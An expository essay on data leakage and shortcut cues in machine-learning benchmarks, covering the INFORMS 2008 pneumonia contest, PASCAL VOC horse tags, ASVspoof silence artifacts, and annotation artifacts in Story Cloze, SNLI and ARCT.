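Most contestants would not think to use a patient's number to detect cancer. The data-mining section of INFORMS, a society for operations research, ran another medical contest the same year in which the cue was in the medical records themselves, which any reasonable system would use. Street (2008) announced in *INFORMS Data Mining Contest* that contestants would predict which hospital patients would catch a resistant infection, so that hospitals could treat them in advance.

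The records did not reliably show who had caught an infection in hospital, so by July the organizers had simplified the task to finding patients with any diagnosis of pneumonia. This gave them clear labels but, as they acknowledged, made the problem much less relevant to doctors. Diagnoses appeared in several of the files, so the organizers had to remove the answers from the test data before releasing it. On August 4, in a post now grouped with *Part 1 submission instructions* (2008) on the contest's blog, they announced that they had removed the pneumonia codes "to (I hope) remove any leakers".

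Removing the pneumonia codes created a new leak. Each hospital record had four slots for diagnosis codes and a separate field indicating whether the record concerned a medical condition or was only a bill. If pneumonia was a patient's only diagnosis, deleting its code left all four slots empty, but the separate field still indicated a medical condition. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) report in *Medical Data Mining*, the same team's account of both contests, that every such test record was certain to be a pneumonia case. Contestants had to prepare their own training data, and anyone who removed the codes as the organizers had would have created the same empty slots there for a system to learn from.

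The same team also won this contest, with an AUC of 0.88. By its own analysis, the leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84. The analytics company LatentView came second with 0.8304, according to the press release *LatentView among the winners at INFORMS 2008 Data Mining Contest* (KDnuggets, 2008). A rule based only on suspicious blanks would therefore have beaten a professional team's statistical model. LatentView's chief executive credited the result to business knowledge and a deep understanding of statistics. That may be right, or the model may have learned from some of the blanks. A score of 0.83 is compatible with both explanations.

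The winners had found the blanks by examining the data, and had given their system a feature that marked them. When they left this feature out, their program ACORA, which builds features automatically from linked tables, still reached 0.88. They concluded that ACORA had probably captured the leak in some way. This is an inference, because ACORA also used information about medications, other illnesses and demographics, some of which could legitimately help to predict pneumonia.

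A smaller experiment strengthens the inference. Rosset and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, that used the number of diagnosis codes in a record. When they entered this as an ordinary number, the model scored 0.80 on held-out data. Each extra code had to shift the prediction in the same direction, so the model could not treat records with no codes as a special case. When they entered the count as categories, each with its own weight, the model could do so, and the score rose to 0.88. Many analysts would make that change for innocent reasons and be pleased with the improvement.

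Rosset and colleagues think such a large gain from such a small change should have aroused suspicion. The gain also implied that the chance of pneumonia doesn't rise or fall steadily with the number of other diagnoses, which would be medically odd. But a high score is suspicious only to someone who knows roughly how high a legitimate score could be. Perlich told Data Skeptic that an AUC above 0.55 for predicting the stock market means something is wrong, and that she refused to believe a model that gave certain people a more than 90 per cent chance of clicking on an advertisement. Few people have a similar sense of what to expect from hospital records, and 0.88 is not an absurd score for detecting pneumonia.

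### What counts as leakage

Perlich and Saharon Rosset later worked with two colleagues on a general theory. Their paper, *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), defines leakage as the introduction of information about the answer "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". It can be hard to judge what is legitimate, as Rosset and colleagues had already explained using the patient numbers from the KDD Cup. If patients got low numbers because doctors had already found their cancer, using the number is leakage. If low numbers belonged to a region where cancer is more common, and the system is going to serve the same regions, using the number is legitimate, though awkward. The data could look identical in both cases, so no statistical test on the data alone can settle the question without knowledge of how the data came about and what the system is for.

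Leaks of this kind also occur outside contests. Rosset and colleagues describe an IBM project to predict which companies would buy its products, partly from the text of their websites. The product name Websphere was an excellent predictor because companies that had already bought the product mentioned it on their sites. Perlich recounts a similar case from Amazon, where a model for finding likely jewelry buyers picked out people who had spent nothing in any other category. The database contained only customers, so anyone who had bought nothing else must have bought jewelry. Held-out customers would have fitted this rule perfectly.

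*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers from 17 fields in which researchers had documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The errors affected 329 studies, and leakage occurred in all 17 fields. The count of 329 is a lower bound because it includes only errors that somebody had looked for and written up.

The jewelry and Websphere leaks both come from mixing information from before a purchase with information from after it. Rosset and colleagues therefore recommend separating the data by time. If a system must predict at time t an outcome that becomes known at t + Δt, every input value must have been recorded by t and not altered by anything that happened later. The INFORMS data could not meet this condition, because hospitals had updated the records after patients developed pneumonia. Rosset and colleagues suggest that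 predictions about whole patients might have met it if every diagnosis had been dated.

Kaufman and colleagues generalize this into a two-step remedy. First, the people who collect the data label each item with what it may legitimately help to predict. The simplest such label is a date. Then the people who build the system train it only on information that is legitimate for the prediction in question, a step Kaufman and colleagues call learn-predict separation. This approach differs from holding out a test set mainly in timing. Organizers usually split off a test set after they have assembled and cleaned the data, when a leak is already in both parts. The labels must be added earlier, and a contestant who downloads finished files cannot add them reliably.

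Separating data by time may not be enough to prevent leakage. Rosset and colleagues write that it guarantees there is no leakage if done successfully, but their own KDD Cup example casts doubt on this. The organizers said they had brought in patients from different periods to get more cancer cases. Even if every X-ray had been taken before the diagnosis, as the rule requires, a system could still have done well by recognizing which period an image came from. The leak would then lie in how the organizers chose the patients, so the labels would have to record that choice as well as the dates.

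## What went unseen in image and sound contests?

The patient numbers and the missing diagnoses came to light because contestants were reading tables, where a careful reader may notice that one column predicts the answer too well. Photographs and sound recordings have no such columns, only many thousands of pixel values or sound samples, and a cue can occupy one corner of a picture or the first tenth of a second of a recording. In the best-known image case, the first published account of the cue appeared nine years after the data's release.

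### The tag on the horse pictures

The 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC contained 9,963 photographs and covered 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and sofas. For each kind, a system ranked the test photographs by how likely they were to show the object. Its score was average precision, which reaches 100 when every photograph with a horse ranks above every photograph without one. The overall score was the mean over the 20 kinds.

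*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared an older system, a Fisher vector classifier, with a newer deep neural network on these photographs. The Fisher vector classifier compares many small patches of a picture with 256 typical patterns from the training pictures and records the differences as a long list of numbers. It makes one list for the whole picture and one for each of seven parts (three strips and four quarters), and a simple linear model then weighs all the numbers. The neural network had learned from the much larger ImageNet collection before the researchers adapted it to PASCAL VOC.

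| Object | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 |
| Mean of all 20 | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The 2016 paper gives the Fisher vector classifier's mean as 55.99. This looks like a misprint, because the 20 scores in the same table average 59.99, and the team's later paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), also gives 59.99. With either mean, the older system was far behind overall but almost level on horses. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it was good at recognizing horses.

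### How relevance propagation makes a heatmap

The team used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out what the two systems were relying on. This method divides a system's score for "horse", for example, among the pixels of the picture, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score. A heatmap displays these shares as colors.

The calculation runs backward through the system, one layer at a time. Each unit in a layer passes its share back to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

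R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above. If a unit has a share of 6 and the two units below it contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. A pixel can also get a negative share, which means it counted against "horse". Several versions of the formula are in use, and they differ, for example, in how they treat negative contributions. For the Fisher vector classifier, the last step spreads each patch's share evenly over its pixels, so the heatmaps are blurrier than the network's.

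The team tested the method by scrambling parts of the pictures. The classifier's score fell faster when they scrambled the regions with the largest shares first than when they scrambled regions in random order. The heatmaps therefore contained some information about what the classifier used.

For boats, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the water. The researchers then tested both classifiers on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the neural network, but the Fisher vector classifier's score was strongly against a boat, and its output was "aeroplane". For a picture of a horse, nearly all the relevance was in the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. The researchers then searched the data and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

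They then ran two intervention tests. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into the corner of a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier had correctly detected no horse in the original picture, but it detected one in the edited version.

The tag cannot account for the whole score of 80.45, because four in five horse pictures didn't have one. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and the classifier also used the hurdles. Tests on individual pictures show that the classifier relied on the tag, but not how many points the tag added. An average over many pictures can miss such a cue. The team's summary measure divided the average relevance outside the object by the average relevance inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier,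 boats scored 1.08 but horses scored only 0.40, and seven other kinds of object scored higher than horses.

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two systems partly to how the Fisher vector classifier divides the picture. It represents the lower left quarter with separate features, so the linear model can easily give weight to something that keeps appearing there. The PASCAL VOC training set is also small and not very varied, whereas the network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and sorrel horses.

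### What the horse case establishes

The team trained the Fisher vector classifier with a public toolkit, using settings published by the toolkit's developers. The developers had reported a mean of 61.69 with the same method, so the classifier fairly represented a leading technique. But it was not a contest entry, and calling it a contest winner goes beyond the evidence. Other details also change when the story is retold. For example, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) write in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that all the horse pictures had the tag.

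The case shows that the artifact was in both the official training and test pictures, and that a standard method would pick it up. Contestants who used similar methods on the 2007 data may well have had the same flaw, but nobody has shown that any particular entry did. People at the contest's workshop had speculated about how much systems relied on an object's surroundings.

### The padding on the aeroplane pictures

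In the 2016 comparison, the neural network seemed to be the sound model of the two. Its heatmaps followed the outlines of objects. By the team's summary measure, aeroplanes were among the objects for which it relied least on the surroundings, and its score for them was its second highest.

The network accepts only square pictures, however, and most photographs are not square, so the researchers had filled the gaps by repeating the pixels along the border. An aeroplane usually has sky around it, so the padding came out as smooth blue strips, and the network learned to use them as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand without noticing this.

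They discovered it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method that automatically sorts heatmaps into groups. It makes a heatmap for every picture of one kind, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and uses a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. The algorithm also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two successive ones suggests that the heatmaps form clearly separate groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group and works out what they have in common.

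SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. For the network's aeroplane pictures, the eigenvalues showed large jumps, and one of the groups depended on the padding. The network's output changed considerably when the researchers padded the pictures differently.

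The horse tags came with the dataset, but the analysts added the padding themselves. A contestant can also introduce an artifact like this while preparing good data, and organizers who check only the data they release would not find it.

SpRAy reduces manual analysis, but *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that it still needed a considerable amount, especially on a collection as large as ImageNet. The group, which includes several of SpRAy's inventors, extended the method to handle millions of pictures. They also explain why accidental artifacts are harder to detect than the "backdoors" that attackers plant in training data. A planted mark has to override everything else in the picture, whereas an accidental cue nearly always appears alongside genuine signs of the right answer, so its influence is weaker and it stands out less.

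### Do heatmaps show what a system has learned?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature salience* that heatmaps mostly highlight whatever is conspicuous in a picture, whether or not the system has learned to use it. If so, heatmaps are a less reliable way to find shortcuts than the horse story made them seem.

Researchers trained neural networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help distinguish cats from dogs. The third had no watermarks.

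Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 in both tests. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the watermark should be much brighter in the first group's heatmaps than in the second's.

Clark and colleagues tried five heatmap methods, including two versions of relevance propagation, and found little difference between networks that had learned from useful watermarks and those that had learned from useless ones. A visible watermark received roughly twice as much relevance per pixel as the picture as a whole, whichever pictures the network had learned from. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in this measure, while the type of watermark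 used in training explained 2 or 3 per cent. Watermarks appeared brightest in the heatmaps of networks that had never seen one in training. A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use a network at all, gave similar pictures.

A second experiment used brightness as the cue in photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on darkened animals and lightened vehicles scored 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when brightness was no longer tied to the right answer, so they clearly depended on it. Yet for four of the five methods, the relevance assigned to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was and hardly at all on how the network had been trained.

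Clark and colleagues name the horse case as a prominent example of the practice they criticize, and they call for a fresh look at earlier successes with heatmaps. Their experiments used one standard type of neural network with default settings, not a Fisher vector classifier, so they don't show that the horse heatmaps were misleading. The conclusion about the tag also has stronger evidence than the heatmaps. A merely conspicuous tag would light up in a heatmap, but pasting it onto a car would not make the classifier detect a horse, as this tag did. The padding result has similar support, because changing the padding changed the output.

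The criticism matters more where nobody has run such a test. SpRAy sorts heatmaps, so if these mainly reflect what is conspicuous, it may form a group around a feature that the system doesn't use, or miss a less noticeable one that it does. Heatmaps also have no particular spot to highlight when a cue is spread over the whole image, like the differences in brightness that the KDD Cup winners suspected. Heatmaps are therefore useful for finding possible cues, but somebody still has to check each one by changing the picture.

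### Sturm's "horses"

Bob Sturm, a music and audio technology researcher, was asking the same question about sound before the horse tags came to light. In a 2014 paper, he proposed a simple method to determine whether a music-analysis system is a "horse", his term for a system that gets its answers from irrelevant cues. He had also examined GTZAN, a benchmark dataset of music sorted by genre, and found several faults that significantly biased the scores, according to *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems* (Chettri, Benetos and Sturm, 2020).

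They also cite a 2019 study by Sturm and two other colleagues, in which top-performing music-labeling systems used features of the signal that people cannot hear. Nobody could have found these cues by listening to the music, which made them harder to detect than the photographer's tag, which a very attentive person could have spotted by looking through the horse pictures.

### Digital silence in ASVspoof 2017

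Sturm's next case was ASVspoof, a series of contests on detecting fake or replayed voices. Some banks and telephone services identify customers by voice, and a thief can try to get in by playing a recording of the customer. The task in 2017 was to tell live speech from replayed speech, and the training data contained 1,508 recordings of each. Each system gave every recording a number, and the organizers set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected the same share of live recordings as it wrongly accepted of replayed ones. That share, called the equal error rate, was the system's score. It is 0 for a perfect system and 50 per cent for one that guesses.

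Bhusan Chettri, a doctoral student of Sturm's in London, examined one popular type of system, the Gaussian mixture model. Such a system uses two probability models, one fitted to genuine speech and one to replayed speech. It cuts a recording into T short frames and calculates

score = (1/T) Σ_t [log P(x_t | genuine) − log P(x_t | replayed)]

where x_t describes frame t. A high score means "genuine".

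Chettri and Sturm reported in *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2018) that some genuine recordings began with a few frames of digital silence, with every value exactly zero, while the replayed recordings did not. The model of replayed speech therefore assigned such frames almost no probability. Because the score is an average over frames, a few frames on which the models of genuine and replayed speech differ enormously can outweigh all the speech that follows.

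To test this, they copied the silent frames from one genuine recording onto every test recording. The equal error rate of their best system rose from 14.82 to 44.44 per cent, which is close to guessing. They tried six ways of describing the sound, and the error rate rose to between 34 and 45 per cent for five of them. For the sixth, it rose only from 17.78 to 18.71 per cent.

They also tried removing the cue by cutting the first 60 milliseconds from every test recording. The best system's error rate rose only to 17.98 per cent, so the silence had lowered it by about three points on this particular test set, where only some genuine recordings had it. Adding silence shows what happens when somebody exploits the flaw. The effect of removing it matters for a ranking, but a bank would care far more about the effect of adding it, since anyone with audio software can put silence at the start of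 a file.

People kept using the data after the flaw was published. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm point to a 2018 paper by another group that reported a zero error rate on both the development and test recordings of this version, although the problem with the silence was well known by then.

### What the repaired version still contained

The organizers released a corrected version 2 in 2018. Chettri and two colleagues then checked all of its training and development recordings, and its 1,298 genuine test recordings, by ear and by eye. They found several differences in how the recordings began.

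| Start of the recording | Genuine, training | Replayed, training | Genuine, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speech in the first 300 milliseconds | 60.5% | about 31% | 69.1% |
| An abrupt click | 36.4% | 2.5% | 41.1% |
| More than 10 milliseconds of digital silence | 19.1% | 0% | 10.1% |
| A telephone keypad tone | 0% | 45.6% | 0% |

Some of the original digital silence therefore remained. The keypad tones came from the way the replayed recordings were made. Their creators strung many sentences together with a tone between each pair, replayed the whole string, and cut it apart at the tones, which sometimes left part of a tone attached to a sentence.

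Chettri and colleagues trained five systems on this data and then altered the recordings. Cutting the first 250 milliseconds from replayed recordings that had a tone changed at most 2.2 per cent of the answers. The tone had looked like an excellent cue, since nearly half the replayed training recordings had one and no genuine recording did, but the systems apparently didn't need it. The researchers suggest that replaying leaves enough other traces for the systems to detect. But the test may understate the tone's importance, because a recording with its opening cut off tends to begin with speech, which in this data is itself a sign of replay.

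The clicks mattered more. One of the five systems was a neural network with a design adapted from the best system in the 2017 contest. When the researchers removed the first 100 milliseconds from genuine test recordings that had a click, this network rejected 23 per cent of those it had previously accepted. The other four systems each rejected between 6 and 12 per cent of theirs.

Two further tests had much larger effects. In one, the researchers trimmed everything before and after the speech from the genuine recordings. In the other, they added a click from a training recording to replayed recordings that the systems had caught. They also retrained all five systems on trimmed speech. The two middle columns show how many percentage points each kind of error rose on the test recordings.

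| System | Equal error rate | Genuine rejected after trimming | Replayed accepted after adding a click | Equal error rate when retrained and tested on trimmed speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network adapted from the 2017 winner | 10.7% | +40 | +41 | 14.6% |
| Smaller network | 13.4% | +22 | +41 | 14.8% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 13.7% | +33 | +48 | 18.3% |
| Cosine distance | 14.8% | +27 | +15 | 18.9% |
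| Support vector machine | 15.6% | +27 | +16 | 19.3% |

After trimming, the network adapted from the winner rejected about half of the genuine test recordings, although the speech in them was untouched. An attacker wouldn't need a real click. A tenth of a second of white noise, as powerful as the speech, raised the share of replayed recordings that got past the smaller network by 56 percentage points.

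The last column shows that, with the cues removed, all five systems could still tell live from replayed speech much better than chance, though their error rates rose by one to five points. The systems had learned something about replay, but they had also learned to accept almost any audio that started the right way.

*Voice biometric system security*, Chettri's 2020 doctoral thesis, describes a reconstruction of a first-placed system that performed about as well as the original, which makes it closer to a contest winner than the horse case. The thesis reports that the network's decisions depended heavily on the very beginning of a recording. The winning entry probably behaved the same way, since it shared the design, but Chettri was testing his own version.

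By 2020, researchers had published more than 60 papers using the ASVspoof 2017 data. According to Chettri and colleagues, none of these had tried to find out why the systems appeared to succeed. This is not strictly true, because Chettri and Sturm had investigated that question in 2018. Chettri and colleagues also have a stake in the question and do not say how they surveyed the papers. Still, the first published account of the silence cue appeared about a year after the contest, compared with nine years for the horse tags. A likely reason is that Sturm had already spent years looking for "horses" in music and knew what to try.

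### The length of the silence in ASVspoof 2019

The next contest, in 2019, had a separate task in which systems had to distinguish real voices from voices made or altered by computer. Müller and colleagues noticed while training detectors for it that the genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at both ends. Engineers usually trim the silence from the recordings they use to train a speech synthesizer, because its arbitrary length interferes with training, so the synthesizer's output has little or none.

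Researchers trained a small neural network to detect artificial speech using only the length of each recording's opening silence, in seconds. Its equal error rate on the test set was 15.1 per cent, so it was right about 85 per cent of the time. On the development set, the error rate was 31.1 per cent. The test set contained more kinds of artificial speech with noticeably short silences, so the cue worked better on the data that decided the ranking than on the data contestants had for checking their systems.

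Full detectors did better than this, with error rates between 5.9 and 8.3 per cent for three common types of neural network. But when Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from all the recordings and retrained the networks, the rates rose to between 26 and 28 per cent. Even with all of the speech, the networks now did worse than the one given only the length of the silence. The error rate of RawNet2, a published system used as an official baseline in the 2021 contest, rose from 3.6 to 15.5 per cent.

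The researchers also gave the three networks the length of the silence as an extra input, and it made no difference. They take this to mean that the networks could already work out that length from the recordings. That fits the other results, though an unhelpful input would also have made no difference.

The trimming results probably overstate how much the detectors relied on the length of the silence. As Müller and colleagues acknowledge, silence in a real recording contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesizer may not imitate well. A detector can legitimately use these cues, but trimming removes them too. The single-number experiment avoids this problem because the network was given only the length. It shows how well length alone predicts the answer, while the trimming results show that something in the silence mattered a great deal to the full detectors.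 Neither experiment shows how much of a given detector's score came from length alone.

Synthesizers do tend to leave out the silence, so length would also be a fair cue if forgers never edited their recordings. But a forger can add a second of quiet background noise in a moment, and a detector that relies on length would then be more likely to accept the fake.

The cue remained in the next contest, ASVspoof 2021. Müller and colleagues submitted their silence-only network's answers to the contest's scoring website, and the network had error rates of 19.9 and 17.4 per cent on the two tasks with artificial speech.

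## What went unseen in language contests?

The uneven silences in the speech contests came from how engineers make artificial voices, but in language contests the cue has more often come from the people who wrote the examples. Organizers typically pay workers on a website to write thousands of short texts, some deliberately wrong, and people word the wrong ones differently.

### The endings of the Story Cloze Test

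Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues released the Story Cloze Test in 2016 to test whether systems could understand simple stories. A system reads four sentences and chooses between two endings. In one example, Sammy's coffee grinder is broken, so he puts his beans in a plastic bag and tries to crush them with a hammer. The right ending is "It worked for Sammy", and the wrong one is "Sammy was not that much into coffee". People get all the items right. The best system in the first experiments scored 58.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

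The creators had been careful. The same worker wrote both endings for each story, so a system could not tell them apart by author. Other workers checked the finished stories. The creators also tried nine simple systems, some of which used only surface features, and all scored close to chance.

In 2017 the test became a shared task with eight teams. Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task*, report that a team from the University of Washington won with 75.2 per cent. The team itself pointed out that its system barely needed the stories. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, give the scores of its parts:

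| System | Reads the story? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Yes | 67.7% |
| Style of the endings | No | 72.4% |
| Both combined | Yes | 75.2% |

The style system was a logistic regression that used the length of an ending, short sequences of words and sequences of four characters. In the word sequences, the team replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels such as "noun", so these features mostly reflected sentence structure. On its own, the style system would have beaten five of the eight entries. The language model was a neural network that estimates the probability of a text. It chose the ending with the higher value of P(ending | story) / P(ending), the factor by which the story changes the ending's probability.

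A system using style alone scored 22.4 points above chance, compared with 25.2 for the winning system. The language model alone scored 17.7 points above chance, so many items must be solvable either way, and the 2.8-point gap understates how much reading the story helped. Still, a contestant could get nearly the whole winning score without reading any stories. Zheng Cai and two colleagues independently found much the same, scoring 72.5 per cent from endings alone.

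The cause was the writing task. Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a common noun, as the one about Sammy and coffee does, and they used more negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more pronouns, more often contained "and", and were slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words compared with 8.47. Having one person write both endings removed differences between authors, but not the difference between writing something sensible and writing something wrong. Schwartz and colleagues point out that liars also use fewer pronouns, and suggest that the two tasks put writers in different states of mind, though they did not test this.

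The Washington team knew what its system was using and published it, as the winners of the 2008 KDD Cup had done, so the winning entry was not a hidden shortcut. Competing teams may have been less aware of what their own systems were using. The organizers left open whether the winning style system had found an artifact of their data or something general about how stories end. They had used test data that was already public, and they said future contests should be blind.

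### The repaired Story Cloze data

A year later, a group that included Mostafazadeh collected new data. *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018) describes two methods they used to get less revealing endings. In one, workers still wrote a right and a wrong ending, but were told to keep them similar in length, subject and tone. In the other, workers received a complete five-sentence story and changed its last sentence until the story no longer made sense. They could not change the length by more than three words or simply insert "not".

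Neither set of instructions helped much. A new classifier given only the endings scored 71.5 per cent on the old data, 70.9 per cent on endings written under the first set and 69.5 per cent on endings written under the second. Its score fell to 64.4 per cent on the finished dataset, after other workers had checked the stories and the researchers had discarded those that the checkers did not all judge as intended. Sharma and colleagues do not explain why filtering made more difference than the instructions, and they acknowledge that 64.4 per cent is still high for a system that is never given the story.

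The new data had a much larger effect on a system from the University of Illinois, which had come second in the contest with 74.4 per cent and led the leaderboard by early 2018 with 77.6 per cent. Its builders had designed it to use a story's sequence of events, emotional course and consistency of topic, which all sound like parts of understanding a story. On the new data it scored 60.8 per cent, below the classifier given only the endings.

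Sharma and colleagues conclude that the Illinois system's story features had also picked up the biases in the old endings. Harder stories are an unlikely explanation for the system's fall of almost 17 points, because a basic method that compares the meanings of words rose from 53.9 to 59.4 per cent on the new data. The Illinois case is closer to an unknown shortcut than anything in the Washington entry, because a sensible description of the system's features did not reveal the problem.

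COPA, an older dataset released in 2011, seemed at first to be free of such cues. Systems must choose which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or result of a third, and the people who wrote the sentences were told to be brief and to avoid names and slang. Schwartz and colleagues' style classifier scored 53.2 per cent on COPA, close to chance, although they cautioned that the dataset is smaller. In 2019, however, another group found words in COPA's answers that correlated with the right choice, according to the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020). One classifier's failure to find a cue is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has none.

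### Half of each SNLI example

In natural language inference, a system is given a "premise" and must decide whether a second sentence, the "hypothesis", is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). The SNLI dataset, released in 2015, made this task a popular benchmark. Its premises were photo captions, and workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

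In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, although the question can't be answered without the premise. Always choosing the most common label scores 34.3 per cent, but the classifier scored 67.0 per cent. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset made in a similar way, it scored between 52 and 54 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the most common label. Adam Poliak and colleagues found similar patterns in several inference datasets the same year.

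The workers had fallen into habits. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. Mentions of cats were also a sign of contradiction, probably because many photographs showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added a reason or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60 per cent of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

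The instructions may have taught the annotators some of these word choices. The sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". In the neutral example, some puppies were running "to catch a stick". "Outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most characteristic of entailment in the whole dataset.

To measure how much this had inflated other systems' scores, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. They then retrained three leading systems on the full data, including the premises.

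| System | All examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" attributes the bulk of the systems' success to easy examples and says that the systems rely heavily on artifacts. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because easy examples make up 67 per cent of the test set and about 72 per cent of the best system's correct answers. A system that repeated the hypothesis-only classifier's guesses would get every hard example wrong. The three systems scored around 70 per cent on those, so they had real skill and were using the premises a good deal. Their SNLI scores were still inflated. The gap of more than 20 points between easy and hard examples suggests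 that they also used the cues, though hard examples may be difficult for other reasons too.

Removing the easy examples would not have fixed the data. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral examples, so its absence becomes a sign of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing such words across the labels.

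Using AI to write the hypotheses has not helped either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a hypothesis-only model, trained on a filtered version of SNLI, that scored 72 per cent on SNLI's test examples and 88 per cent on examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently follow the same patterns as the workers', only more consistently. People still train models on SNLI itself, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model's strongest signs of contradiction are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

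### Negation at SemEval-2014

The 2018 results came three years after SNLI's release, but Gururangan and colleagues credit Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier with showing in 2014 that negation was highly predictive in SICK, an inference dataset used for a shared task at SemEval that year. If so, researchers could have read about the negation cue a year before SNLI was released.

In *Illinois-LH*, Lai and Hockenmaier (2014) describe their contest entry and list negation as one of its useful features, along with word alignment and synonyms, but they don't report it as a flaw in the dataset. Using negation can be legitimate. A system comparing "A man is playing a guitar" with "No man is playing a guitar" should notice the "no", and SICK's creators included negation to test how systems handle it. Negation becomes a shortcut when a system answers "contradiction" without checking what the "no" contradicts.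 The 2018 experiments removed the premise and established that this shortcut worked on SNLI. The 2014 result was a reason to check the next dataset for the same pattern, and it was published in the proceedings of a contest on the same task.

Once researchers started looking for such cues, they found many. Schlegel and colleagues collected 69 papers on weaknesses in language-inference data and systems. Six were from 2014 to 2017, 17 from 2018 and 38 from 2019. The rise is steep, although the search method favors later work because they found the papers by following citations to and from three well-known ones, including Gururangan and colleagues' paper.

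### "Not" in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

A contest at SemEval-2018 asked systems to find the unstated assumption in an argument. Each item has a reason, a claim and two candidate assumptions, called warrants. In one item, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, in which case the reason would support the opposite claim. The organizers built every item so that the wrong warrant reverses the argument.

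Only one team in the contest scored above 60 per cent. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, later trained BERT, a language model from Google, 20 times with different random starting points. Its best run scored 77 per cent, while people without training averaged about 80. Niven and Kao did not trust the result, because the task requires knowledge about the world that nobody had given the system. They looked at the items BERT usually got right and noticed that the word "not" mattered, as the organizers' own analysis of the entries had already suggested.

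To measure how useful a word could be, they defined three quantities. For a cue k in a dataset of n items:

- its applicability, α, is the number of items in which k appears in one warrant but not the other;
- its productivity, π, is the share of those α items in which the warrant containing k is the right one;
- its coverage, ξ, is α/n.

Suppose a system chooses the warrant with "not" whenever only one has it, and guesses otherwise. Its expected accuracy is then

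accuracy = ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = ½ + ξ(π − ½)

The last column of the table applies this formula to Niven and Kao's figures.

| Data | Productivity of "not" | Coverage | Accuracy of the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

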